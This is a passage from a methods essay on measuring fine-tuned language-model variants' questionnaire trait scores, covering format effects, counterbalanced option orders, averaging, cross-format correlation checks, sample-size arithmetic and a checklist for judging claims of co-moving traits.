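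A pilot with few variants estimates $V$ poorly. In Kishore's example, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from four wordings runs from 0.016 to 0.996. The researcher can instead decide what difference between variants would matter and check whether the design could detect it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* gives the smallest detectable difference between two systems as 1.96 times the square root of twice the error variance. The error variance here is $F/K + E/(KR)$, so the smallest detectable difference is 0.96 scale steps with one format and 0.34 with eight.

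All of this assumes that formats are drawn independently. Counterbalanced pairs can do better or worse than independent draws, depending on how much of $F$ comes from option order. If order accounts for 0.06 of the 0.08, the pairs cancel that part, and four pairs reach a reliability of 0.80. If order has no effect, the eight formats in four pairs amount to only four different formats, and reliability is 0.62 instead of the 0.73 from eight independent ones. Since order often has a large effect on questionnaire answers, pairs are usually the better choice.

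Kishore suggests using six to ten checked paraphrases to make the estimate of prompt variance more stable. Eight format variants, arranged in four pairs, are a reasonable minimum, but a significance test may require more.

### Testing a difference between two variants

Ordinary significance tests can report false differences far too often when many answers share a few formats. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had models play 100 invented shoppers and say whether they would buy a product that a customer had asked for. They divided 50 paraphrases of a request for sneakers into two groups and tested whether the shoppers preferred one group. Both groups asked for the same thing, so a standard sign test should have reported a difference in only 5% of runs. In random samples of 50 shoppers, with five paraphrases per group and five repeats, it reported one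 in 35% to 71% of runs for nine of the ten models. The tenth model always said yes. A paraphrase tended to move all the shoppers in the same direction, but the test counted their answers as 50 independent pieces of evidence.

A questionnaire study makes the same mistake if it treats 60 items as independent when they all share the same few formats. Helm and Priebe instead compute one difference per paraphrase, reverse the signs at random many times, and count how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed average. In the same setting, this test indicated a difference in 2% to 7% of runs.

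For two variants, the natural unit is the counterbalanced pair. Four pairs allow 16 combinations of signs, so even if all four differences have the same sign, as in the example above, the p-value can't fall below 2/16, or 0.125. Six pairs allow 64 combinations, which lowers the minimum to about 0.03. A test at the usual 5% level therefore needs at least six pairs, or 12 formats.

For a fixed number of model calls, using more formats and fewer repeats also makes real differences easier to detect. When Helm and Priebe compared sneakers with boots using Ministral 14B, the chance of detecting a difference was 49% with five paraphrases and 20 repeats, and 100% with 20 paraphrases and five repeats.

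### When the measuring instruments differ more

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of $V$, $F$ and $E$ for language models' stated preferences. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, loss of memory between conversations and human oversight, using five instruments with five repeats each. In one instrument, the model chooses between two outcomes, and in another it predicts such a choice. Two others measure the level of a stated cost or benefit, given in numbers or in words, at which the model changes its decision. In the fifth, the model gives an exchange rate between outcomes.

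Hung measured each model's profile, meaning how it ranked the 15 outcomes. Excluding noise, 87.6% of the model-specific variance in profiles depended on the instrument. When Hung simulated data with no instrument effect, the same calculation gave 27.8% on average and 36.5% at the 95th percentile, so the result is well above what the method would produce by chance.

Hung's variances, about 0.028 for $V$, 0.196 for $F$ and 0.328 for $E$, fit the formula above. A single answer from one instrument would have a reliability of 0.051. With five instruments and five repeats, the reliability was 0.348. Doubling the repeats would raise it only to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. With five repeats each, reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

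These figures cover only five of the eight models. Hung dropped Hermes 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 3.1 70B because the analysis required a score in every cell. Hermes often reached the length limit before answering, and Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and answered zero to every scored exchange-rate question. Models that refuse may well have unusual profiles, so the remaining five are not a neutral sample. A comparison of variants could end up with a similarly skewed sample if fine-tuning makes some of them refuse more.

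This result does not justify planning for 38 formats, because Hung's instruments differ far more than the formats of one questionnaire item do, and the study did not vary the wording within any instrument. Closely related instruments agreed well. Averaged over models, outcome profiles correlated at 0.99 between the choice and the predicted choice, and at 0.86 between the numerical and verbal versions, which are probably the closest to two formats of one item. The correlation between the choice and the numerical version was only 0.01.

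The study also does not measure a format's push, which matters most for trait scores. Hung standardized each model's scores within each instrument, which removes any shift that affects all outcomes equally. In the score equation, a format's push is such a shift. The 87.6% therefore measures how instruments reorder preferences, and any uniform push would add to it.

### When all traits share the same formats

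Randomizing formats reduces spurious correlation between traits but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose each format pushes answers by +1 or −1 with equal probability, and all traits use the same eight randomly drawn formats. If five formats push by +1 and three by −1, the average push is +0.25, which shifts every trait score in proportion to each variant's sensitivity to format.

The covariance formula still applies, with the average push replacing the single format's push. Over many draws, the square of the average push has a mean of 1/8. In the earlier example of two unrelated traits with only forward-keyed items, the covariance from the push falls from 0.16 to 0.02, and the variance of each score falls from 0.25 to 0.11. The false correlation therefore drops from 0.64 to 0.02 / 0.11, or about 0.18. An unlucky draw, with six pushes one way and two the other, would leave a correlation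 of 0.31.

Counterbalanced pairs, which present each item with its options in both orders, remove the remaining format bias completely if reversing the options reverses the bias. They do not remove bias from the instruction or wording that has the same direction in both orders.

A separate random draw sets the instructions and separators for each trait, and every variant receives the same formats for a given trait. The format effects that remain after averaging are then unrelated between traits, so the false correlation between two traits is zero on average. In any one study, it can still be about as large as with shared draws, but it is as likely to be negative as positive. False correlations among several traits look like a general change in character when they all tend to be positive, and separate draws remove that tendency.

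Drawing formats separately for every item reduces the error further without more model queries. On a ten-item scale, the average push then comes from 80 draws instead of eight, and the typical size of the false correlation in the example falls to about 0.02. The analysis is more complicated, though, because no format covers a whole scale. The researcher can't list a trait score for each format and has to estimate the spread with a mixed model.

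Given this arithmetic, I would use counterbalanced pairs for order and labels, and draw instructions, wordings and separators separately for each item. The only reason not to use this design is that it is inconvenient.

### Costs and cheaper methods

Suppose a study gives 20 variants a 300-item questionnaire in eight formats, with one answer per format and each item in a new conversation. It needs

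$$300 \times 8 \times 20 = 48{,}000 \text{ calls}$$

Three repeats would raise the total from 48,000 calls to 144,000, while a 60-item questionnaire with one repeat would need only 9,600. Hung's study made 11,528 calls in 102 minutes, and at that rate 48,000 would take about seven hours. Helm and Priebe made 1.5 million calls. The computation is modest by the standards of the field, although having the model reason before each answer can multiply it.

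PromptEval, a method from 2024, covers many formats without asking every question in each of them. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, assign questions to formats so that each format gets about the same number of questions and each question appears in about the same number of formats. They then estimate the missing combinations with a model from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer to question $j$ in format $i$ is

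$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is higher for formats that help the model and $\beta_j$ is higher for harder questions. On MMLU, the method estimated the spread of accuracy over 100 prompt templates at the cost of about two ordinary runs with a single template.

PromptEval is designed for answers scored right or wrong, so a five-point questionnaire would need a different model. But the balanced assignment is useful by itself. A researcher could spread 300 items over 48 formats, with each item in eight of them, and make the same 48,000 calls. A researcher who needs only the average trait score doesn't have to estimate results for the item-format combinations that weren't run.

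Another possible shortcut is to correct the option probabilities. For RBCorr, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) take about 100 questions on which each option is correct equally often and average the log-probability that a model gives each option label. A label that the model favors regardless of content has a high average. They subtract these averages from the model's log-probabilities on all other questions, then choose the option with the highest result. On a set of yes/no reading questions, the correction raised the accuracy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model from 59.0% to 87.9%.

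The method transfers poorly, which is a serious weakness for fine-tuned variants. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections calculated for one model to others in the same family and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the improvement in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Only 10.42% of attempts succeeded, and the rate was the same when they moved corrections between prompt formats. A correction for the starting model may therefore be wrong for its variants, and each variant would need a new one for every format.

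Questionnaire items also have no correct answers with which to balance the calibration set. Pairs of opposite statements might serve instead, but the correction would still push a model toward using all five options about equally, which an unbiased respondent would not necessarily do. Averaging over both option orders does not assume that a respondent should use the options equally.

### Evidence that averaging works

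Schwager and colleagues suggest averaging answers over all their prompts to remove the effects of the prompt, but they did not test this. The evidence for averaging comes mostly from other tasks.

Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, tested averaging over prompt templates on text classification. Their template ensembles average the probability of each answer over several templates and choose the answer with the highest average. When classifying text as positive or negative, Llama 2 70B had an average accuracy of 0.83 with a single template (standard deviation 0.14) and 0.95 with ensembles of five templates (standard deviation 0.01). Most of the gain came from the first four or five templates.

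The best templates for one model were also often not the best for another, even within a family. This is a good reason not to choose one "reliable" format and use it for every variant. The gain in accuracy has no equivalent in a questionnaire, so only the greater stability carries over.

Messing's results show what can happen without averaging. In one analysis, language models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. With one judge, one prompt and 2,000 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. The rate was higher for smaller samples, because more data narrowed the interval around the result of one particular setup. Intervals that included the variation between judges and prompts contained the average at least 95% of the time. On a safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, the wording of the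 prompt by itself for less than 0.5%, and judges reacting differently to the same wording for another 12.4%. Adding judges would have helped more there than adding wordings, and researchers can find this out in advance with a pilot.

The closest test on survey questions is in *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis that compares answers from Google's 2022 PaLM models with human answers to the World Values Survey. Single prompts gave unstable results, and even capitalizing "God" could change the answers. Johnson therefore wrote 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question and averaged the answer probabilities across them, which made the results more stable and easier to replicate.

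Averaging over paraphrases reduced the effect of wording, but the models still chose positive answers such as "very important" too often, whatever the question, because this preference was present in every paraphrase. Johnson estimated each answer's probability without a real question and divided by this baseline, which roughly halved the probability of "very important" for a question on religion. One description of the procedure also replaces the baseline with the distribution of human answers. A comparison of variants should omit this step because it would make a model look more human by construction.

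## Checking what remains after averaging

Averaging over option orders can leave very little behind. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) put 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The questions cover topics such as sex, health insurance and income. They recorded the probability of each option letter, first in the survey's own order and then averaged over all possible orders, or over a sample of orders when there were too many.

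With the answer choices in the survey's own order, the answers depended more on the model than on the question. Census respondents split almost evenly on sex, and most answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but each base model spread its probability about equally widely on both questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced much of this to a preference for the letter A. When the choices are shown in every order, a model without letter preferences picks each letter equally often, so a model that picks A 80% of the time on two-option questions has an excess of 30 percentage points. Every model had a substantial preference of this kind, and instruction tuning did not weaken it.

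After averaging, the base models' answers were close to uniform regardless of the question or model size, and most of the differences between them disappeared. On a personality questionnaire, a variant that always picks A would likewise score 3 on every trait after averaging and look moderate, even though its answers don't depend on the statements.

The paper's abstract overstates the result for instruction-tuned models when it says that models "across the board" trend toward uniform answers. These models' averaged answers varied much more from question to question, though they were usually still more even than the census. GPT-4's answers came closest to people's, but they were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions. Census questions are also an odd test because a language model has no sex or health insurance, so giving each option equal probability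 may be sensible.

On opinion surveys, the models most resembled the groups whose answers were spread most evenly across the options. Santurkar and colleagues found base models closest to lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. In their data, these groups' answers were the closest to uniform within the categories of income, politics, and religion, so the resemblance may be weak evidence of the models' opinions.

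### Newer models

No study seems to have repeated the census test on current models. The closest evidence suggests that newer models don't answer at random once the order is balanced, but they do use rating scales unevenly.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tested eight open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, and averaged each model's answers over both scale directions. After this averaging, long and short questionnaires gave similar rankings of each model's values (average rank correlation 0.74) and Big Five traits (0.77). Random answers would have given correlations near zero. The short questionnaires largely reuse items from the long ones, which makes agreement easier, but the models must still have responded to something in the items.

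*More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied nine of the newer models that return a probability for each option instead of text. The tasks had correct ratings, for example of how toxic a comment is. The team measured how far the number of scale levels a model's choices effectively covered fell short of the number covered by the correct ratings. If the correct ratings cover five levels evenly and the choices cover the equivalent of three, the shortfall is 40 points. On six tasks with graded scales, the average shortfall was 35.0 to 52.5 points, depending on the model, and randomizing the order reduced this range to 26.1 to 46.0. On tasks with unordered categories, almost no shortfall remained after randomizing.

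*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models compressed their ratings toward the middle of the scale, but Gao and colleagues found no common direction. For one model, JEV 1.13, the most frequent choice was in the lower part of the scale on 21 tasks, in the middle on 9 and in the upper part on 6.

How answers were read from the model probably explains some of the contrast with the census study. In Gao and colleagues' data, the most probable options fell mostly on a few levels of the scale, while the average probabilities were spread over nearly all of it. A researcher who used the probabilities would have seen answers closer to uniform.

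Fine-tuning on 32,000 rating examples restored normal use of the scale on the eight tasks it covered. On other graded tasks, it also helped a 4-billion-parameter model but had mixed effects on a smaller one. Training on one kind of rating can therefore change how a model variant uses unrelated scales, and averaging over option orders would not remove the resulting correlation between scores.

### What averaging leaves in the scores

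| What remains | Sign in the averaged data |
|---|---|
| Pull to the midpoint | Forward- and reverse-keyed answers both move toward 3, so high traits fall and low traits rise |
| Agreement with statements in any order | Answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items rise together, before reverse-scoring, in both option orders |
| Extreme answering | More answers of 1 and 5 on all scales. The co-movement shrinks when answers are reduced to disagree, neutral and agree |
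| Real differences in what models say about themselves | Forward- and reverse-keyed answers move in opposite directions in every format |
| A format that changes the question | The share of neutral answers or refusals jumps in one format |

An average score of 3 on a 1-to-5 scale can come from random picking, from choosing the neutral option every time, or from a moderate trait. The spread of the individual answers helps distinguish the first two, since uniform random answers have a standard deviation of 1.41 and constant neutral answers have a standard deviation of 0. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* found that human respondents who answered more randomly tended to use the midpoint less.

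The neutral option can also be a considered answer. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models compared pairs of values and could reply "equal preference" or "depends". They gave one of these replies between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. *Mind the Gap* counts "depends" as a valid position on a complex moral question.

Adding obviously true statements to the questionnaire, such as "Five is larger than two", could measure the pull toward the midpoint directly, though this is untested. A variant whose answers always depend on the statement should average 5 on these. If it averages 4.4 over balanced formats, about 30% of its answers did not depend on the statement, because 3 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. An agreeableness score of 3.84 would then correspond to a trait of 3 + 0.84 / 0.7 = 4.2. This correction is rough, since a model's answers may depend more reliably on a statement about numbers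 than on one about itself.

Researchers can also recompute the correlations without the variants that do badly on such statements. Psychologists exclude inattentive respondents for a similar reason. The methods article *Careless Responding* argues that leaving them in often produces false or inflated findings.

Meyer and colleagues' formulas show that if a variant tends to agree with statements wherever "agree" appears among the options, this bias remains after averaging. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong preferences of this kind, for yes or for no, in recent instruction-tuned and reasoning models. In factor analyses of people's answers, agreement often appears as one factor for positively worded items and another for negatively worded ones, according to *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*.

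The calculation has to use the answers as given, before reverse-scoring. In an audit that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė corrected, people's answers to 13 reverse-keyed items were already reverse-scored in the data file, but the models' answers were not, which roughly doubled the apparent difference between people and models on those items. The audit's index of agreement also subtracted the average for reverse-keyed items from the average for forward-keyed items instead of adding them, so it rose when answers followed the content. Fixing the reverse-scoring changed the best text-generating model in the audit from GPT-5.4-mini to MiniMax M3.

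**Extreme answering.** Recoding each answer as disagree, neutral or agree can separate a tendency to choose end points from a change in the trait. In the earlier example, four answers move from 4, 4, 4 and 2 to 5, 5, 5 and 1. The trait score rises, but the recoded score stays the same because three answers are still above the midpoint and one is still below it. Recoding also discards real differences in strength, so a smaller correlation afterwards suggests, but doesn't prove, that extreme answering contributed to the original one. Recoding matters most after training like the insecure-code fine-tuning described earlier, which doubled the share of end-point answers.

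Differences that remain after averaging may be real differences in how the models describe themselves. The researcher hoped to find these, but they may not extend to behaviour. For the same eight models, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* also built profiles from how likely each model was to give particular replies to 104 real user queries. Earlier work with 681 people had linked the replies to values and traits. The rankings from these profiles correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.28 to 0.31 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for traits.

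People's questionnaire scores did predict which of the replies they identified with, so the two methods are related. The researchers attribute part of the gap to items that make it obvious what they measure, which lets a model give the socially desirable answer. When they rewrote the items to be less obvious, the models answered less consistently. Fine-tuning could thus change a variant's self-descriptions on several traits at once, and this would be a real effect that appears in every format.

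Adding a neutral option changes the question, so averaging scores from formats with and without one produces a score for neither question. Researchers should compare the formats one by one before averaging them, and separately report any that differ in meaning.

### The cross-format check

A cross-format correlation relates one trait measured in one format to another trait measured in a different format. Researchers who saved a separate score for each format can calculate it without any further model calls. For traits $t$ and $u$ in formats $f$ and $g$, the score equation gives

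$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_{t,f},\, Y_{u,g}) = \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_t, \theta_u) + w(t)\,w(u)\,d(f)\,d(g)\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$$

With a single format, the push was squared, so it always counted as positive. Here the two formats' pushes are multiplied together, so the result is negative when they push in opposite directions.

In the earlier example of two forward-only scales, each trait has a standard deviation of 0.3 across variants, and format sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.4. We now assume that the two traits have a true correlation of 0.5, so their covariance is 0.045. The pushes are +1 and −1, and there is no random error.

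| How the researcher measures the two traits | Covariance | Variance of each score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the same format | 0.045 + 0.16 = 0.205 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| In formats with opposite pushes | 0.045 − 0.16 = −0.115 | 0.25 | −0.46 |
| Both averaged over the two formats | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The drop from 0.82 to −0.46 shows the format's effect. Half the sum of the first two covariances, 0.045, comes from the traits, and half their difference, 0.16, comes from the format.

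A single cross-format correlation, such as the −0.46, does not estimate the relationship between the traits. If the second format had no push, the cross-format correlation would be 0.045 / (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30, which is still below the true 0.5 because the first format's push adds variance to one of the scores. Researchers should therefore compare covariances or use the correlation between the averaged scores.

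The averaged scores are right only if the pushes cancel. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) warns that the midpoint between a forward and a reversed scale is the wrong centre if the bias is not symmetric. If the second format pushes by −0.5 instead of −1, the average push is +0.25 and the averaged scores correlate at 0.55. The error is small here, but it grows as the two pushes differ more in size.

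The check misses other biases because they are the same in both formats. The next table keeps the true correlation at 0.5 and changes what else differs between the variants. For the pull to the midpoint, both traits average 4.2, and each variant gives a neutral answer to the statements it ignores. The share of statements ignored averages 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| What differs between variants besides the traits | Same format | Opposite formats | Averaged |
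|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for a place in the list | 0.82 | −0.46 | 0.50 |
| Equally strong tendency to agree in any format | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pull to the midpoint | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Reversing the order of the options leaves the neutral option in the middle, so a variant that defaults to it has its scores compressed toward the midpoint equally in both formats. The formats share this compression just as they would share a trait, so averaging them does not remove it.

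If the correlation drops sharply between formats, that is good evidence that the format helped make the scores move together. A correlation that stays the same is weaker evidence for traits, because tendencies to agree, choose extreme answers or choose the midpoint would also leave it unchanged. Scales with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items control for agreement, but the other two tendencies require the checks on single answers described above.

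### Two uses of Campbell and Fiske's comparison

Campbell and Fiske's criteria are a stricter version of the same idea. Measurements of one trait by two methods should correlate positively, and more strongly than measurements of different traits do, whether those come from different methods or the same one. The scores in the example with opposite pushes fail these criteria, because a trait's correlation with itself across formats is (0.09 − 0.16) / 0.25 = −0.28, far below the 0.82 between different traits in one format.

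In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the criteria to 75 fictional characters and public figures played by language models. They measured six narrow traits, such as assertiveness and creative imagination, in three ways. The model rated itself on a questionnaire, chose between courses of action in everyday situations, and wrote free answers that another model scored. Four models played every character from five kinds of description, which gave 360 tests.

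| Criterion | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| A trait correlates with itself across methods | 99% |
| It does so more strongly than different traits across methods | 79% |
| It does so more strongly than different traits within one method | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

The same-method comparison was the hardest to pass, as expected if there is a method factor. Results also depended heavily on the trait. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination passed the same-method comparison in only 18% of cases. The average of 71% is therefore a poor guide to any particular trait.

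A set of fine-tuned variants would be harder to test. Zhang and colleagues correlated scores across characters played by the same model, so any bias shared by all the characters dropped out. Variants can each have a different bias, which stays in the correlations. The characters also differed widely, and one of the five descriptions explicitly stated their traits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model has a response style that affects all three methods.

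Contreras compared models instead of characters. The 25 models answered five new scales about chatbot habits and a standard Big Five questionnaire, giving 25 correlations between the new scales and the Big Five traits. The largest was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. Contreras concludes that a sample of 25 models has "almost no resolving power" for single correlations.

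Both questionnaires used the same five-point format, so comparing them can't show whether the results hold across formats. Agreement bias could also have inflated the largest correlation, because the boldness scale has few reverse-keyed items and Contreras scored extraversion from its forward-keyed items alone. The full extraversion scale had an alpha of only 0.17, compared with 0.93 for the forward-keyed items, and Contreras attributes this gap to agreement bias. Dropping the reverse-keyed items made the scale look reliable but removed the items that help offset that bias.

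Contreras also tested the chatbot habits with a second method, in which the models chose between four possible responses to a described situation, shuffled anew each time. Scores from these choices had an average correlation of −0.07 with scores from the rated statements about the same habits, which fails even the easiest criterion. The choices may measure something else, since picking the most likely of four responses differs from rating how well one statement fits. The result doesn't show which method, if either, measures the habits.

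### How many variants a correlation needs

With 25 independent models, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. An observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.69. If the true correlation is 0.40, a study of 25 models will fail to detect it about half the time. Contreras estimates that detecting it with 80% probability would take about 50 models.

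| Independent models | Smallest significant correlation | True correlation detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

These figures are for one planned correlation. When a study tests 25 of them, as Contreras did, the largest has to exceed about 0.59 to be significant after the usual corrections for multiple testing. Using more items, formats or repeats makes each score more accurate but doesn't increase the number of models.

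Variants of one base model are rarely independent. Suppose 24 variants come from four training recipes, with six variants each, and the recipe accounts for 80% of the variation in both trait scores. The sampling variance of a correlation near zero is then about 1 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 4.2 times what it would be for independent variants. The 24 variants provide about as much information as six independent ones, so the smallest significant correlation rises from 0.40 to roughly 0.8.

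The conclusion is also limited because the study tested variants of only one base model. The traits may vary together differently in variants of another.

Linguists have the same difficulty with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a model that estimates one correlation between language families and another between languages within a family. For two features of word structure and word order, the estimated correlation between families was clearly positive. Within families, the estimate was 0.50, but the interval ran from −0.67 to 0.98, so the correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. Researchers could group variants by training recipe in the same way. A simpler check is to leave out one recipe at a time and see whether the correlation remains.

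### Judging a claim that traits moved together

1. **Look for more than one format.** If every variant answered in a single option order, the co-movement may come from that order. Treat the claim as open unless the scales have equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items.
2. **Compare correlations within and between formats.** If the correlation drops sharply or changes sign between formats, use the scores averaged over balanced formats instead.
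3. **Look at forward- and reverse-keyed items separately, before reverse-scoring.** If both averages rose or fell together, the change is in response bias. A trait change moves them in opposite directions.
4. **Check the distance from the midpoint.** If high traits rose while low traits fell, or the reverse, ask for the share of neutral and end-point answers in each variant.
5. **Check that all formats ask the same thing.** Set aside any format with a different number of options, a different role or a different readout.
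6. **Count training recipes as well as variants.** With fewer than about 25 independent variants, only a large correlation means much, and its interval should appear beside it.
7. **Ask what the claim is about.** If it concerns how the models behave, look for evidence from behaviour, because questionnaire scores that pass every check above still describe only what the models say about themselves.
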